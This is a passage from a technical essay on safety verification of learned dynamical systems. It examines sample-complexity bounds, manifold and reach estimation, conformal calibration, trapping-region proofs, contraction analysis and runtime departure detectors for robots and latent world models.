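The probability that at least one of the N cells is empty is at most N times as large. It is therefore no more than δ if

m ≥ (1/p) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

A four-dimensional set with ten cells per axis has N = 10,000 cells. If all are equally likely, p is 10⁻⁴. For a 99.9 percent chance of hitting every cell, δ is 10⁻³ and m is 10,000 × (9.21 + 6.91), or about 161,000 samples.

| Dimension of the set | Equally likely cells | Samples needed |
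|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1,150 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 161,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 21 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 2.5 billion |
| 26 | 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁷ |

The ambient dimension does not appear in the formula, so a low intrinsic dimension reduces the data needed as well as the number of cells. But equally likely cells are the best case, because p cannot exceed 1/N.

Suppose instead that one of the 10,000 cells has probability 10⁻⁹. A million samples miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.999. To have a 99.9 percent chance of hitting it at least once, we need ln(1,000) × 10⁹, or about 6.9 billion, samples. The calculation is the same whether the cell is on a curve or in 26 dimensions. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the probability of the least likely cell, and much less on the number of cells, because only the logarithm of that number enters the formula.

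### Why samples give no upper bound on the dimension

A verifier who knew p could collect enough data, but the data do not reveal p. Let P be a distribution on a low-dimensional set, and let R be a distribution on a high-dimensional set somewhere else. Define a mixture that draws from R with probability p and from P otherwise:

Q = (1 − p)P + pR

Among m samples from Q, at least one comes from R with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If none does, the samples have the same distribution as m samples from P, so no test can distinguish them.

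Suppose P has dimension 4, R has dimension 8, and a procedure correctly reports "at most 4" for 99 percent of million-point samples from P. With p = 10⁻⁹, it reports the same for at least 98.9 percent of samples from Q, where the right answer is 8. The same argument works for any other dimension and for the extent of the set, because R can be arbitrarily large and far away. Without further assumptions, no finite sample gives a useful upper bound on the set's dimension or extent.

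A p this small can still matter. If 10,000 robots each took ten steps a second, and each step were an independent draw from Q, one of them would enter the high-dimensional set about every three hours.

### What the reconstruction theorems assume

Mathematicians can prove that samples reveal a manifold, but only by excluding distributions like Q. Niyogi and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the samples are drawn uniformly from the manifold. They collect enough samples that every point of the manifold is probably within ε/2 of one, then draw a ball of radius ε around each sample. The balls then contain the manifold, which is what a verifier needs. The theorem also concludes that the union of the balls has the same homology as the manifold, which roughly means the same number of separate pieces and holes.

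For this to work, ε has to be less than half the manifold's reach. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines the reach as the largest τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has only one nearest point on it. The reach of a sphere is its radius. A small reach means the manifold either bends sharply somewhere or comes close to touching itself. For example, two parallel sheets 0.02 apart have a reach of at most 0.01.

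For noisy data, Niyogi and colleagues assume only that a sample lands near any given point of the manifold with at least some minimum probability, which is a weaker condition than a uniform distribution. This minimum serves as p in the sampling bound. It also limits N, because at most 1/p separate balls can each have probability p. The condition excludes the mixture Q unless p is large enough for the samples to reveal R.

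The reach matters because it limits what the samples can miss. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) compares a flat sheet with a sheet that has one smooth bump. If the reach is 1, a bump 0.01 high must be at least about 0.4 across. On a four-dimensional sheet of width 1, about 7,900 of a million evenly spread samples land on a bump that wide. If the reach is 0.01, a bump of the same height can be as narrow as 0.035, and on average fewer than one sample in a million lands on it.

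Genovese and colleagues use this comparison to find the best accuracy that any method can guarantee. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. A verifier who knew that this distance was at most 0.01 could expand the estimated manifold by 0.01 in every direction and be certain to include the true one. Apart from constants and logarithms, the best possible average error is

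m^(−2/(2+d))

For a million samples, that is about 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.01 in four. The ambient dimension again does not appear, which favours the low-dimensional argument. However, Genovese and colleagues say the estimator in their proof is not practical. They offer a simple alternative with an error of order (ln m/m)^(1/n), where n is the ambient dimension. For a million samples from a two-dimensional set described by 26 variables, this is about 0.65, ignoring the constant, so the estimate may be wrong by more than half the width of the set.

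In *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, Aamari and Levrard (2017) obtain faster rates for smoother manifolds. They assume that the density lies between two known positive limits, that the reach is above a known minimum, and that the user knows d. They also prove that the minimum reach is necessary. Without it, two parts of the manifold can nearly cross at a point, and no estimator can reliably determine which part's direction is correct. The worst-case average error in the estimated direction is then at least 0.5 for any number of samples, on a scale where 1 means perpendicular.

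Newer results still require such conditions. For example, *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points* (2025) extends the approach of Niyogi and colleagues to curved surrounding spaces, but assumes a positive reach and conditions on curvature.

### Why the assumptions cannot come from the same data

Estimating the density at a point requires a lower bound on the manifold's reach. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) proves that, without such a bound, the worst-case error is always at least half the gap between the highest and lowest densities allowed. Even with the bound, estimating the density where samples landed does not show whether the manifold has another part where none did.

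Similarly, Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno (2021), in *Universally consistent estimation of the reach*, prove that no finite sample can determine whether the reach is zero. They prove this by cutting a tiny cone-shaped hole out of the region the data occupy. The hole reduces the reach to zero but removes so little probability that the samples are unlikely to reveal it. They compare this to deciding from a sample whether a distribution has a finite mean.

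Assuming the reach is positive, the estimator converges to the true reach from above. This is unsafe because a verifier who overestimates the reach will collect too few samples. On a flat ring with a reach of 0.25, the average estimate was 0.262 from 500 points and 0.255 from 1,500.

Users also can't tell from convergence alone when the estimate is good enough. Aamari, Kim and colleagues show that knowing a minimum reach, and even the manifold's direction at every sample, is not enough to uniformly bound the error in estimating the actual reach. The bound also requires a limit on how quickly the curvature changes, so checking the reach from data requires a further assumption.

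Theorems about estimating the dimension itself, such as those in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016), also assume a minimum reach. Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues note in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds* that methods for testing whether data lie near a manifold typically assume that the samples follow some statistical process. These assumptions are reasonable for describing a data set, but a safety proof would need evidence for them from another source, such as the system's equations.

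Data analysts and safety verifiers also treat rare points differently. Blumberg, Gal and colleagues (2012) point out that a small fraction of bad samples can completely change the result of persistent homology, a method that tracks pieces and holes at different scales. An analyst would like to remove such points as noise, but for a verifier, a few isolated points may be the only evidence of a dangerous part of the reachable set.

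### Conformal calibration

A user can avoid assumptions about density and curvature by accepting a guarantee about probability instead of coverage. Conformal calibration provides one. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use it for robots that plan from camera images. Their planner works in a learned latent space, with states of 10 or 24 numbers in the tasks that have safety constraints. The calibration has three main steps:

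1. Apply the latent model to m recorded transitions and compute a score for the size of each prediction error.
2. Sort the scores and let q be the one at position (m + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
3. Plan as if the error at every step could be anything with a score of up to q.

This works if the next score is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the m + 1 scores does not change their joint probability. The next score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. With 999 recorded scores and δ = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest, and the next score exceeds it with probability at most 10 in 1,000. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

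Nath and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability equally among the T steps of a plan, so that the risks of the individual steps add up to at most the allowed total. The planner computes a tube around the planned path that should contain the true latent states with the chosen probability. It keeps this tube away from states that a learned classifier marks as unsafe, and inside an ellipsoid that excludes the most unusual 10 percent of the calibration states. The planner therefore tries to avoid rare states instead of covering them, which is sensible as long as nothing pushes the robot out of the ellipsoid.

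Excluding rare errors still takes many samples with calibration. If (m + 1)(1 − δ) exceeds m, no recorded score is large enough to serve as q, and the method has to set q to infinity. A finite q requires m to be at least 1/δ − 1, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per step takes about a billion transitions.

The guarantees in these experiments are much weaker than that. Nath and colleagues set the miscoverage level to 0.1 for two tasks and 0.4 for a third, in which two robot arms move a rope over an obstacle. If 0.4 is the allowance for a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only that the true states stay inside the tube with 60 percent probability. Plans in these tasks cover 5 or 10 steps, while the recorded rope runs average about 80. The proof also seems to omit the error from using a linear approximation of the latent model to compute the tube, because the theorem adds no margin for it.

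The probability is an average over the random choice of calibration data and of the next transition, so it does not bound the failure rate in each state. A method with a 1 percent failure rate may fail every time in a region that the robot enters 1 percent of the time. The maze filter's much higher error rate for the block is a milder example.

Exchangeability itself is doubtful here for two reasons. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the models were trained on those same transitions, their errors are probably smaller there than on new ones, which would make q too small. The planner also behaves differently from the experts who produced the data. In one task, a robot arm has to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. Nath and colleagues report that the arm tends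 to lift the cube because of how the model was trained, and the unconstrained planner broke the limit in every trial. The safe planner therefore has to follow paths that may be uncommon in the expert data.

### When the policy changes

Delgrange and co-authors give guarantees for finite latent models that weight the error in each state by how often a policy visits it. A guarantee of this kind can be strong for common states and empty for rare ones. If the average error is at most ε and the policy spends a fraction w of its time in some state, the error in that state can be as large as

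ε/w

If the average error is 0.001, the error in a state where the policy spends a tenth of its time is at most 0.01. For a state where it spends one ten-thousandth of its time, the bound is 10, which is uninformative if the error is a probability, since a probability can't exceed 1. The average puts no bound on the error in states the policy never visits, even if they are reachable.

The weights are also specific to one policy in one environment. Suppose a new policy makes every event at most W times as likely as the old one did. If the old policy failed with probability δ, the new one fails with probability at most Wδ. This bound is useful when the policies are similar, but W can grow quickly over a run. If the new policy makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely, a sequence of 100 actions can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as likely. If the new policy takes an action the old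 one would never take, W is infinite and the old data give no guarantee.

A change in the environment has the same effect. A robot calibrated in an empty warehouse has no conformal guarantee in a warehouse with people in it, even if its software is identical. Conformal and visit-weighted guarantees can still be useful after such a change, but they require new data collected with the policy that will run. This is awkward during training, when each improvement to the policy changes the states it visits.

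### When a small failure probability is enough

Many users do not need a proof that covers every state. A warehouse operator might accept a robot that drops one parcel in 1,000 trips. For that operator, states that occur once in a billion trips hardly matter.

For such a requirement, the mathematics is simple. If a run fails with probability p, then m independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

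p = −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

By the rule of three, m runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/m. Three thousand successful trips would be enough for the warehouse.

The rule can also make an abstraction with few cells useful. Suppose a verifier fixes a set of cells, proves that the transitions between them are sound, and checks that no path through them reaches an unsafe state. A run can then fail only by leaving the cells. If 3,000 new runs all stay inside, the failure probability is at most 0.1 percent per run, with 95 percent confidence. This calculation uses neither the intrinsic nor the ambient dimension. The result is consistent with the mixture argument, because the runs give a bound on how often the system leaves the cells but no information about where it goes when it does.

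The runs have to be new, since cells drawn around a set of runs always contain those runs. Peper and colleagues used the same 10,000 samples to find the transitions and to estimate what they had missed, which is presumably part of the reason they got a much weaker bound, a tenth instead of 3 in 10,000. The runs also have to be independent. A million steps from ten long runs count as only ten runs, unless someone can show that the steps are nearly independent.

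Small experiments establish little by this standard. The planner of Nath and colleagues had no safety violations in 35 trials on the rope task and none in 35 trials on a two-joint arm task, but by the rule of three its failure rate on each task could be as high as about 9 percent. On the cube task it kept within the height limit in 33 of 35 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 17 percent on the failure rate. The improvement over other methods is still clear, because the same planner without constraints kept the rope clear of the obstacle in only 54 percent of trials.

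For rare and serious accidents, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. To support a limit of one failure in a billion runs, testers need three billion runs without a failure, and they have to start again after a significant change to the software. The rule also gives no protection against an opponent that searches for failures, as the program that beat KataGo did, because the opponent's games do not come from the distribution sampled in testing.

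Testers who have a simulator and a list of cells can save time by starting a run directly in a cell of probability 10⁻⁹ instead of waiting for the system to enter it. Starting once in each of 10,000 cells takes 10,000 runs, however rarely the system would visit those cells by itself. One run per cell does not prove what every state in the cell will do, and this method cannot test states outside the listed cells.

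## What would prove that a system stays near a low-dimensional set?

Samples can't show whether some allowed trajectory goes where no recorded one has gone. To rule that out, a verifier needs a neighbourhood U of the estimated set, with proofs that every allowed trajectory enters U and that no trajectory in U ever leaves it (U is forward invariant). U has to be thin compared with the cells, but it doesn't have to match the true set exactly. The estimated manifold serves as a first guess at U's shape.

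*The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) describes the same two conditions for proving where a global attractor lies. The dynamics must map a region into itself, and every trajectory from a large initial volume must eventually enter that region.

### Checking the boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave U only through its boundary. A trajectory that starts in U therefore stays there if the velocity points inward at every boundary point under every allowed disturbance.

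Suppose a state moves around in a plane, and its distance r from the centre changes at the rate

dr/dt = r − r³ + w

where the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in either direction. Without the disturbance, the state approaches the circle r = 1, which has dimension 1. Let U be the ring between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1. At the outer edge, r − r³ is −0.231, so r falls even if w is 0.1. At the inner edge it is 0.171, so r rises even if w is −0.1. No trajectory can leave the ring. A ring from 0.96 to 1.04 fails the check, because at its outer edge the inward pull is only 0.085 and the disturbance can overcome it.

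The first statement needs its own proof. A state that starts at r = 0.05 moves outward at a rate of only 0.05, so the disturbance can hold it near the centre forever. If the state starts at r = 0.11 or more, the outward pull always exceeds the disturbance, and the state reaches the ring in under 100 time units. The verifier has to exclude starts near the centre or handle them separately, and also check the states the system passes through on its way to the ring.

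This example took only two calculations because the pull is the same at every angle. In general, the boundary of a neighbourhood in n dimensions has n − 1 dimensions, even if the neighbourhood surrounds a curve. With 26 variables and ten cells per axis, checking cell by cell that the neighbourhood is forward-invariant could take about 10²⁵ boundary cells. The successful proofs avoid this by enclosing most directions in a single interval each.

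### Following a few waves and bounding the rest

Mathematicians have done this for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, whose state is a curve with infinitely many variables. Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2017), in *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line*, write the curve as a sum of sine waves. If aₖ is the amplitude of the wave that fits k times around the loop, it changes at the rate

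k²(1 − νk²)aₖ + (products of pairs of amplitudes)

They set the viscosity ν to 0.1212, which corresponds to a loop of length about 18 in the units of the earlier measurements. At this viscosity, the first term makes waves 1 and 2 grow and all the others decay. Wave 3 decays at a rate of 0.8, and wave 16 at about 7,700.

Their program stores a range for each of the first 15 amplitudes. For the infinitely many others, it assumes that |aₖ| is at most S·q⁻ᵏ, for some S and some q above 1. It then applies the boundary check to this bound. If an amplitude is at its limit, damping pulls it inward at a rate proportional to k⁴q⁻ᵏ, while the products can push it outward at most at a constant times k²q⁻ᵏ. Damping is stronger for every k above some number, so one inequality covers infinitely many amplitudes.

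The check on the tail is valid only while the first 15 amplitudes stay within known bounds. The program therefore repeats the check at every short time step and updates the bounds with interval arithmetic, which rounds outward so that they always contain the true values.

With this method, Wilczak and Zgliczyński proved that the equation is chaotic. They chose two periodic solutions and showed that, for any order of visits to their surroundings, some trajectory follows that order. The proof used 24 small sets, most of them placed along routes between the two solutions. It took 86 minutes on 84 processors.

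The theorem shows that some trajectories stay near the 24 sets, but a safety proof needs a different kind of statement. Each set has an exit direction, along which the dynamics stretch it beyond its own edges, so other trajectories can leave. The theorem also doesn't show that the chaotic set attracts any trajectories.

The method goes back to *Rigorous Numerics for Partial Differential Equations*, in which Zgliczyński and Mischaikow reduced the equation to a few variables with a bounded disturbance from the neglected waves. For ν = 0.1, they located a resting state to within 3 × 10⁻¹³ but could not determine definitively whether it was stable. They knew that the equation has an inertial manifold, and the theorem establishing this is the strongest support for premise 1. But they found the estimates of the manifold's dimension impractical for their purposes, so the theorem did not help them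 compute a proof.

Attraction is harder to prove than existence because it requires bounds on how small differences between solutions evolve. Banaśkiewicz (2026) computed such bounds in *Rigorous $C^1$ integration of dissipative PDEs* for two equations driven by a periodic force or coefficient. He proved that each of 22 versions of the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, has a periodic orbit that attracts every solution starting within some distance δ of it. The theorem guarantees only that δ is positive, so the region could be tiny.

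For the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction, *Computer-assisted validation of the existence of periodic orbit in the Brusselator system* (2023) proved that a periodic orbit exists. Simulations suggest that the orbit attracts nearby states, but Banaśkiewicz still lists proving this as future work.

### A trapping region in 387 dimensions

A result on delay equations comes much closer to what a verifier needs. In *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps*, Szczelina and Zgliczyński (2023) studied the Rössler system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. They added a term, scaled by 0.001, that depends on the variables' values one time unit earlier. The state then consists of three curves, each tracing one variable over the last time unit.

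They divided the time unit into 32 pieces and, for each variable, stored four numbers per piece plus the present value. That makes 129 numbers per variable and 387 in total. Another 96 intervals bound everything these numbers leave out.

They looked at the state each time it crossed a chosen section where the first variable is zero, which fixes one of the 387 coordinates. The set they chose in that section is 8.5 units long in one direction and has a fixed half-width, scaled to 1, in each of the other 385. They cut it into 200 pieces along the long direction only, followed each piece to its next crossing, and checked that it landed inside the original set. Trajectories that start in this set therefore keep returning to it forever.

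| Added term | Range in the long direction (allowed: −3.9 to 4.6) | Largest half-width in the other 385 directions (limit: 1) | Largest remainder (limit: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.79 to 3.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Copy of the system's own equations | −3.83 to 3.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Sines of products of variables | −3.79 to 3.92 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The proofs took between 16 and 23 minutes on a laptop. Cutting each of the other 385 directions in half as well would have multiplied the 200 pieces by about 10¹¹⁶. One interval was enough for each of those directions because the dynamics shrink the set there by more than the errors widen it. I think these proofs are the best evidence for the low-dimensional argument, because the computation is sound and the number of pieces depends on the one long direction.

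However, Szczelina and Zgliczyński could estimate the shape of the set in advance by taking a trapping region of the ordinary three-variable system and following its solutions back by one time unit. They proved nothing about trajectories that start outside this set. For the Mackey–Glass equation, which has no such three-variable system, they proved only that three periodic orbits exist, in neighbourhoods less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ wide. The subdivision algorithm covered the whole observed attractor of this equation with five million boxes, but without a proof.

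Proving that a system has a trapping region can take a lot of work, even with few variables. *Rigorously proven chaos in chemical kinetics* (2024) notes that simulations often suggest a chaotic system stays in some region, but that proving it requires methods tailored to each system. The proofs in *A mechanism for growth of topological entropy* (2025), including one for a trapping region, took about six hours on 360 parallel threads.

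### Contraction across the manifold

In a trained network, there is no reason for the sixteenth variable to decay thousands of times faster than the third, so a verifier has to work out from the weights which directions shrink.

Most systems cannot contract in every direction. According to *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), a strongly contracting system whose equations do not change with time has a single resting state, which attracts every other state. Its attractor has dimension 0. A walking robot cannot settle into a resting state because it has to keep moving, so the useful property for it is contraction toward the manifold, with free movement along it.

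*HALO* (2026), which studies learned latent models of locomotion, makes a similar distinction. Its theorem shows that stability in the latent space implies stability in the original system, but only for states exactly on the manifold. Extending the result to a neighbourhood of the manifold also requires the system to converge towards the manifold fast enough.

The usual test for contraction uses the Jacobian J, the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly variable j affects the rate of change of variable i. If the largest eigenvalue of

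(J + Jᵀ)/2

is at most −c at every state in a convex region, the distance between two trajectories in that region shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). To test contraction across a manifold, the verifier applies this to the directions that lead off it, and also has to bound how motion along the manifold affects them.

A program can propagate intervals through a network to bound every entry of J over a large region. That takes n² intervals instead of 10ⁿ cells, but the bounds can be too loose to prove that the system contracts. Suppose every diagonal entry of J is −1 and every other entry lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With 5 variables, the other entries in a row add up to at most 0.4, so the largest eigenvalue is at most −0.6 and the system contracts. With 26 variables, they can add up to 2.5, and the bound rises to +1.5.

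The real system might still contract. If Jᵢⱼ always equals −Jⱼᵢ, the off-diagonal entries cancel in J + Jᵀ and the largest eigenvalue is −1 for any n. Bounding each entry with a separate interval loses this relation.

Splitting the region into smaller boxes narrows the intervals. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) does this for a neural controller, using interval bounds on the network and its Jacobian in each box. The number of boxes depends on how loose the bounds are, and it again grows exponentially with n if every axis needs splitting.

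The region where the test holds also matters. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) gives conditions on a network's weights that guarantee contraction, but defines contraction within a set that is already forward invariant, because a trajectory could otherwise leave the region where the conditions hold. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) argues that trained autoencoders tend to contract near their training examples. This is encouraging for typical states, but training examples may be scarcest at the boundary of the neighbourhood.

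### How large are the verified systems?

Most systems that people verify after training are still small. In 2025, *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reported the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum controlled by a network that receives the pendulum's full state. A contraction metric is a measure of distance under which trajectories get closer together, even if the ordinary distance between them sometimes grows. The method avoids the Jacobian and uses a specialised network verifier.

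A Lyapunov function also proves forward invariance. It decreases along every trajectory, so a trajectory that starts inside one of its level curves can't leave. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verified the decrease for a pendulum in less than a second on an ordinary processor. The general-purpose solver dReal was still unfinished after an hour in two of four trials on the pendulum and three of four on a three-variable system. The paper's method also handled a robot arm, using interval bounds on the network's derivatives to speed up the check.

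*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates and formal tools to check them. Its test problems include forward-invariance problems with 6 and 10 variables. The 10-variable system is a controlled Hopfield network, a simple type of recurrent network. These problems are harder than a pendulum problem, but they have far fewer dimensions than the latent space of a typical world model.

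*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines training and verification by propagating whole sets of states through the network during training. If the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid without a separate check. The paper proves that the computation grows polynomially and reports particularly good results on high-dimensional systems. But polynomial computation per training step doesn't guarantee that the loss will reach zero, and the bounds on the sets can be too loose here too.

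### Networks built to contract

A designer can avoid the check by choosing a network that contracts whatever its weights are. *Residual-Corrected Physics-Informed Neural Network KKL Observers with Input-to-State Stability Guarantees* (2026) gives an example for an observer, a program that estimates a system's state from measurements m. Its latent state z changes at the rate

½(K − Kᵀ)z − cz + b + Bm − Wᵀ diag(q) tanh(Wz + Um + d)

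where c and every entry of q are positive. Consider two copies that receive the same measurements but start from different latent states, and let e be the difference between them. The first term rotates e without changing its length, because eᵀ(K − Kᵀ)e is always zero. The second shrinks e at the rate c. The terms b and Bm are the same in both copies, so they cancel. Since tanh always increases, the last term can only shrink e further. The distance therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−ct), for all weights and in any number of dimensions.

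The examples in that paper use 5 latent numbers for a system with 2 variables and 7 for one with 3. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) builds a larger contracting network, with 128 latent numbers and 9 measurements. Its proof is meant to guarantee that the largest eigenvalue is at most −2.5, but the values computed on 26,888 validation steps are around −2.2. The two figures may use different scalings. Both are negative, as contraction requires, but only the proof covers states outside the validation data.

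For an observer, contraction means that the latent state depends less and less on its starting value. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the physical system stays near a manifold, since the same would happen if the observer were tracking a lorry as it tipped over.

An energy function can also build in forward invariance while letting the state keep moving. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) gives the learned model an energy function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If friction at the rim removes energy at least as fast as any allowed input can add it, the ball stays in the bowl. The paper uses this approach because checking an ordinary network after training scales poorly with the number of variables and the size of the network. It tests the method on long simulated drone flights. However, the bowl may be much thicker than the set of states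 the drone visits, so an abstraction that fills the bowl with cells could still need a very large number of them.

### From the model to the real system

All these guarantees concern a model. A lemma that Wilczak and Zgliczyński use to control their neglected waves also shows what it takes to extend such a guarantee to a real system. Let l be the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 for the model, over a convex region that contains both trajectories. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's velocity and the real one along the real trajectory. If both start from the same state, the distance between them after time t is at most

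δ · (e^(lt) − 1)/l

With δ = 0.1 and l = −2, the distance never exceeds 0.05, so the verifier can widen the neighbourhood by that amount. With l = 1, the bound reaches 14.7 after 5 time units, which is probably too large to be useful. Contraction keeps model errors from accumulating, and a verifier can compute l from the model alone.

The value of δ has to come from the real system. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the delayed Rössler system, the equations are exact and the programs themselves bound all the errors. For a network trained on data, δ is as hard to bound as the forward error of a latent model. Forcing a model to contract can increase δ if the real system doesn't contract.

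### Watching for departures

Without such a proof, an engineer can monitor the system while it runs. A detector measures the state's distance from the manifold, and if that distance exceeds a threshold, a fallback controller takes over, for example by stopping the vehicle. If the detector and fallback are reliable, an abstraction like that of Reed and colleagues could count everything outside its domain as safe instead of unsafe.

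This requires the fallback to be safe from every state in which it might take over. Those states lie off the manifold, so they can differ in all n dimensions, and a grid over them would bring back the original state explosion. The fallback may be simple enough to prove safe without dividing the states into cells. For example, a lorry at 25 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in the detector adds 12.5 metres. Braking is then safe only if the road is clear for 75 metres and the brakes still work, and the departure from the manifold may itself have ruled this out. A drone needs a different fallback, because it would fall if it stopped its motors.

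The detector also has to respond in time. If the distance from the manifold grows at a rate g, the detector responds at distance a, and the fallback works up to distance b, the time available is

ln(b/a)/g

In Farazmand and Sapsis's system with two slow variables and one fast one, the deviation grew at a rate of about 333. A detector with a threshold of 0.001 would give 0.014 time units of warning before the deviation reached 0.1. A threshold ten times lower would add only 0.007, and a threshold below the sensor noise would cause constant false alarms.

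No choice of threshold helps with a departure that the sensors don't record, such as the lorry's overheated brakes.

Similar detectors have missed far too often to support a proof. The safety filter of Seo and colleagues missed 5 percent of unsafe states in the car test, and the burst predictors described earlier missed 4 to 18 percent of their targets. These detectors measure danger rather than distance from a manifold, so their miss rates are only a rough guide to how often a manifold detector would miss.

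An imperfect detector can still reduce risk considerably. If one trip in 1,000 leaves the manifold and the detector misses 5 percent of departures, about one trip in 20,000 continues without the fallback. By the rule of three, 60 departures without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but collecting them would take about 60,000 ordinary trips. Testers can save time by causing departures on purpose, but the measured miss rate then applies only to the kinds of departure they thought to cause.
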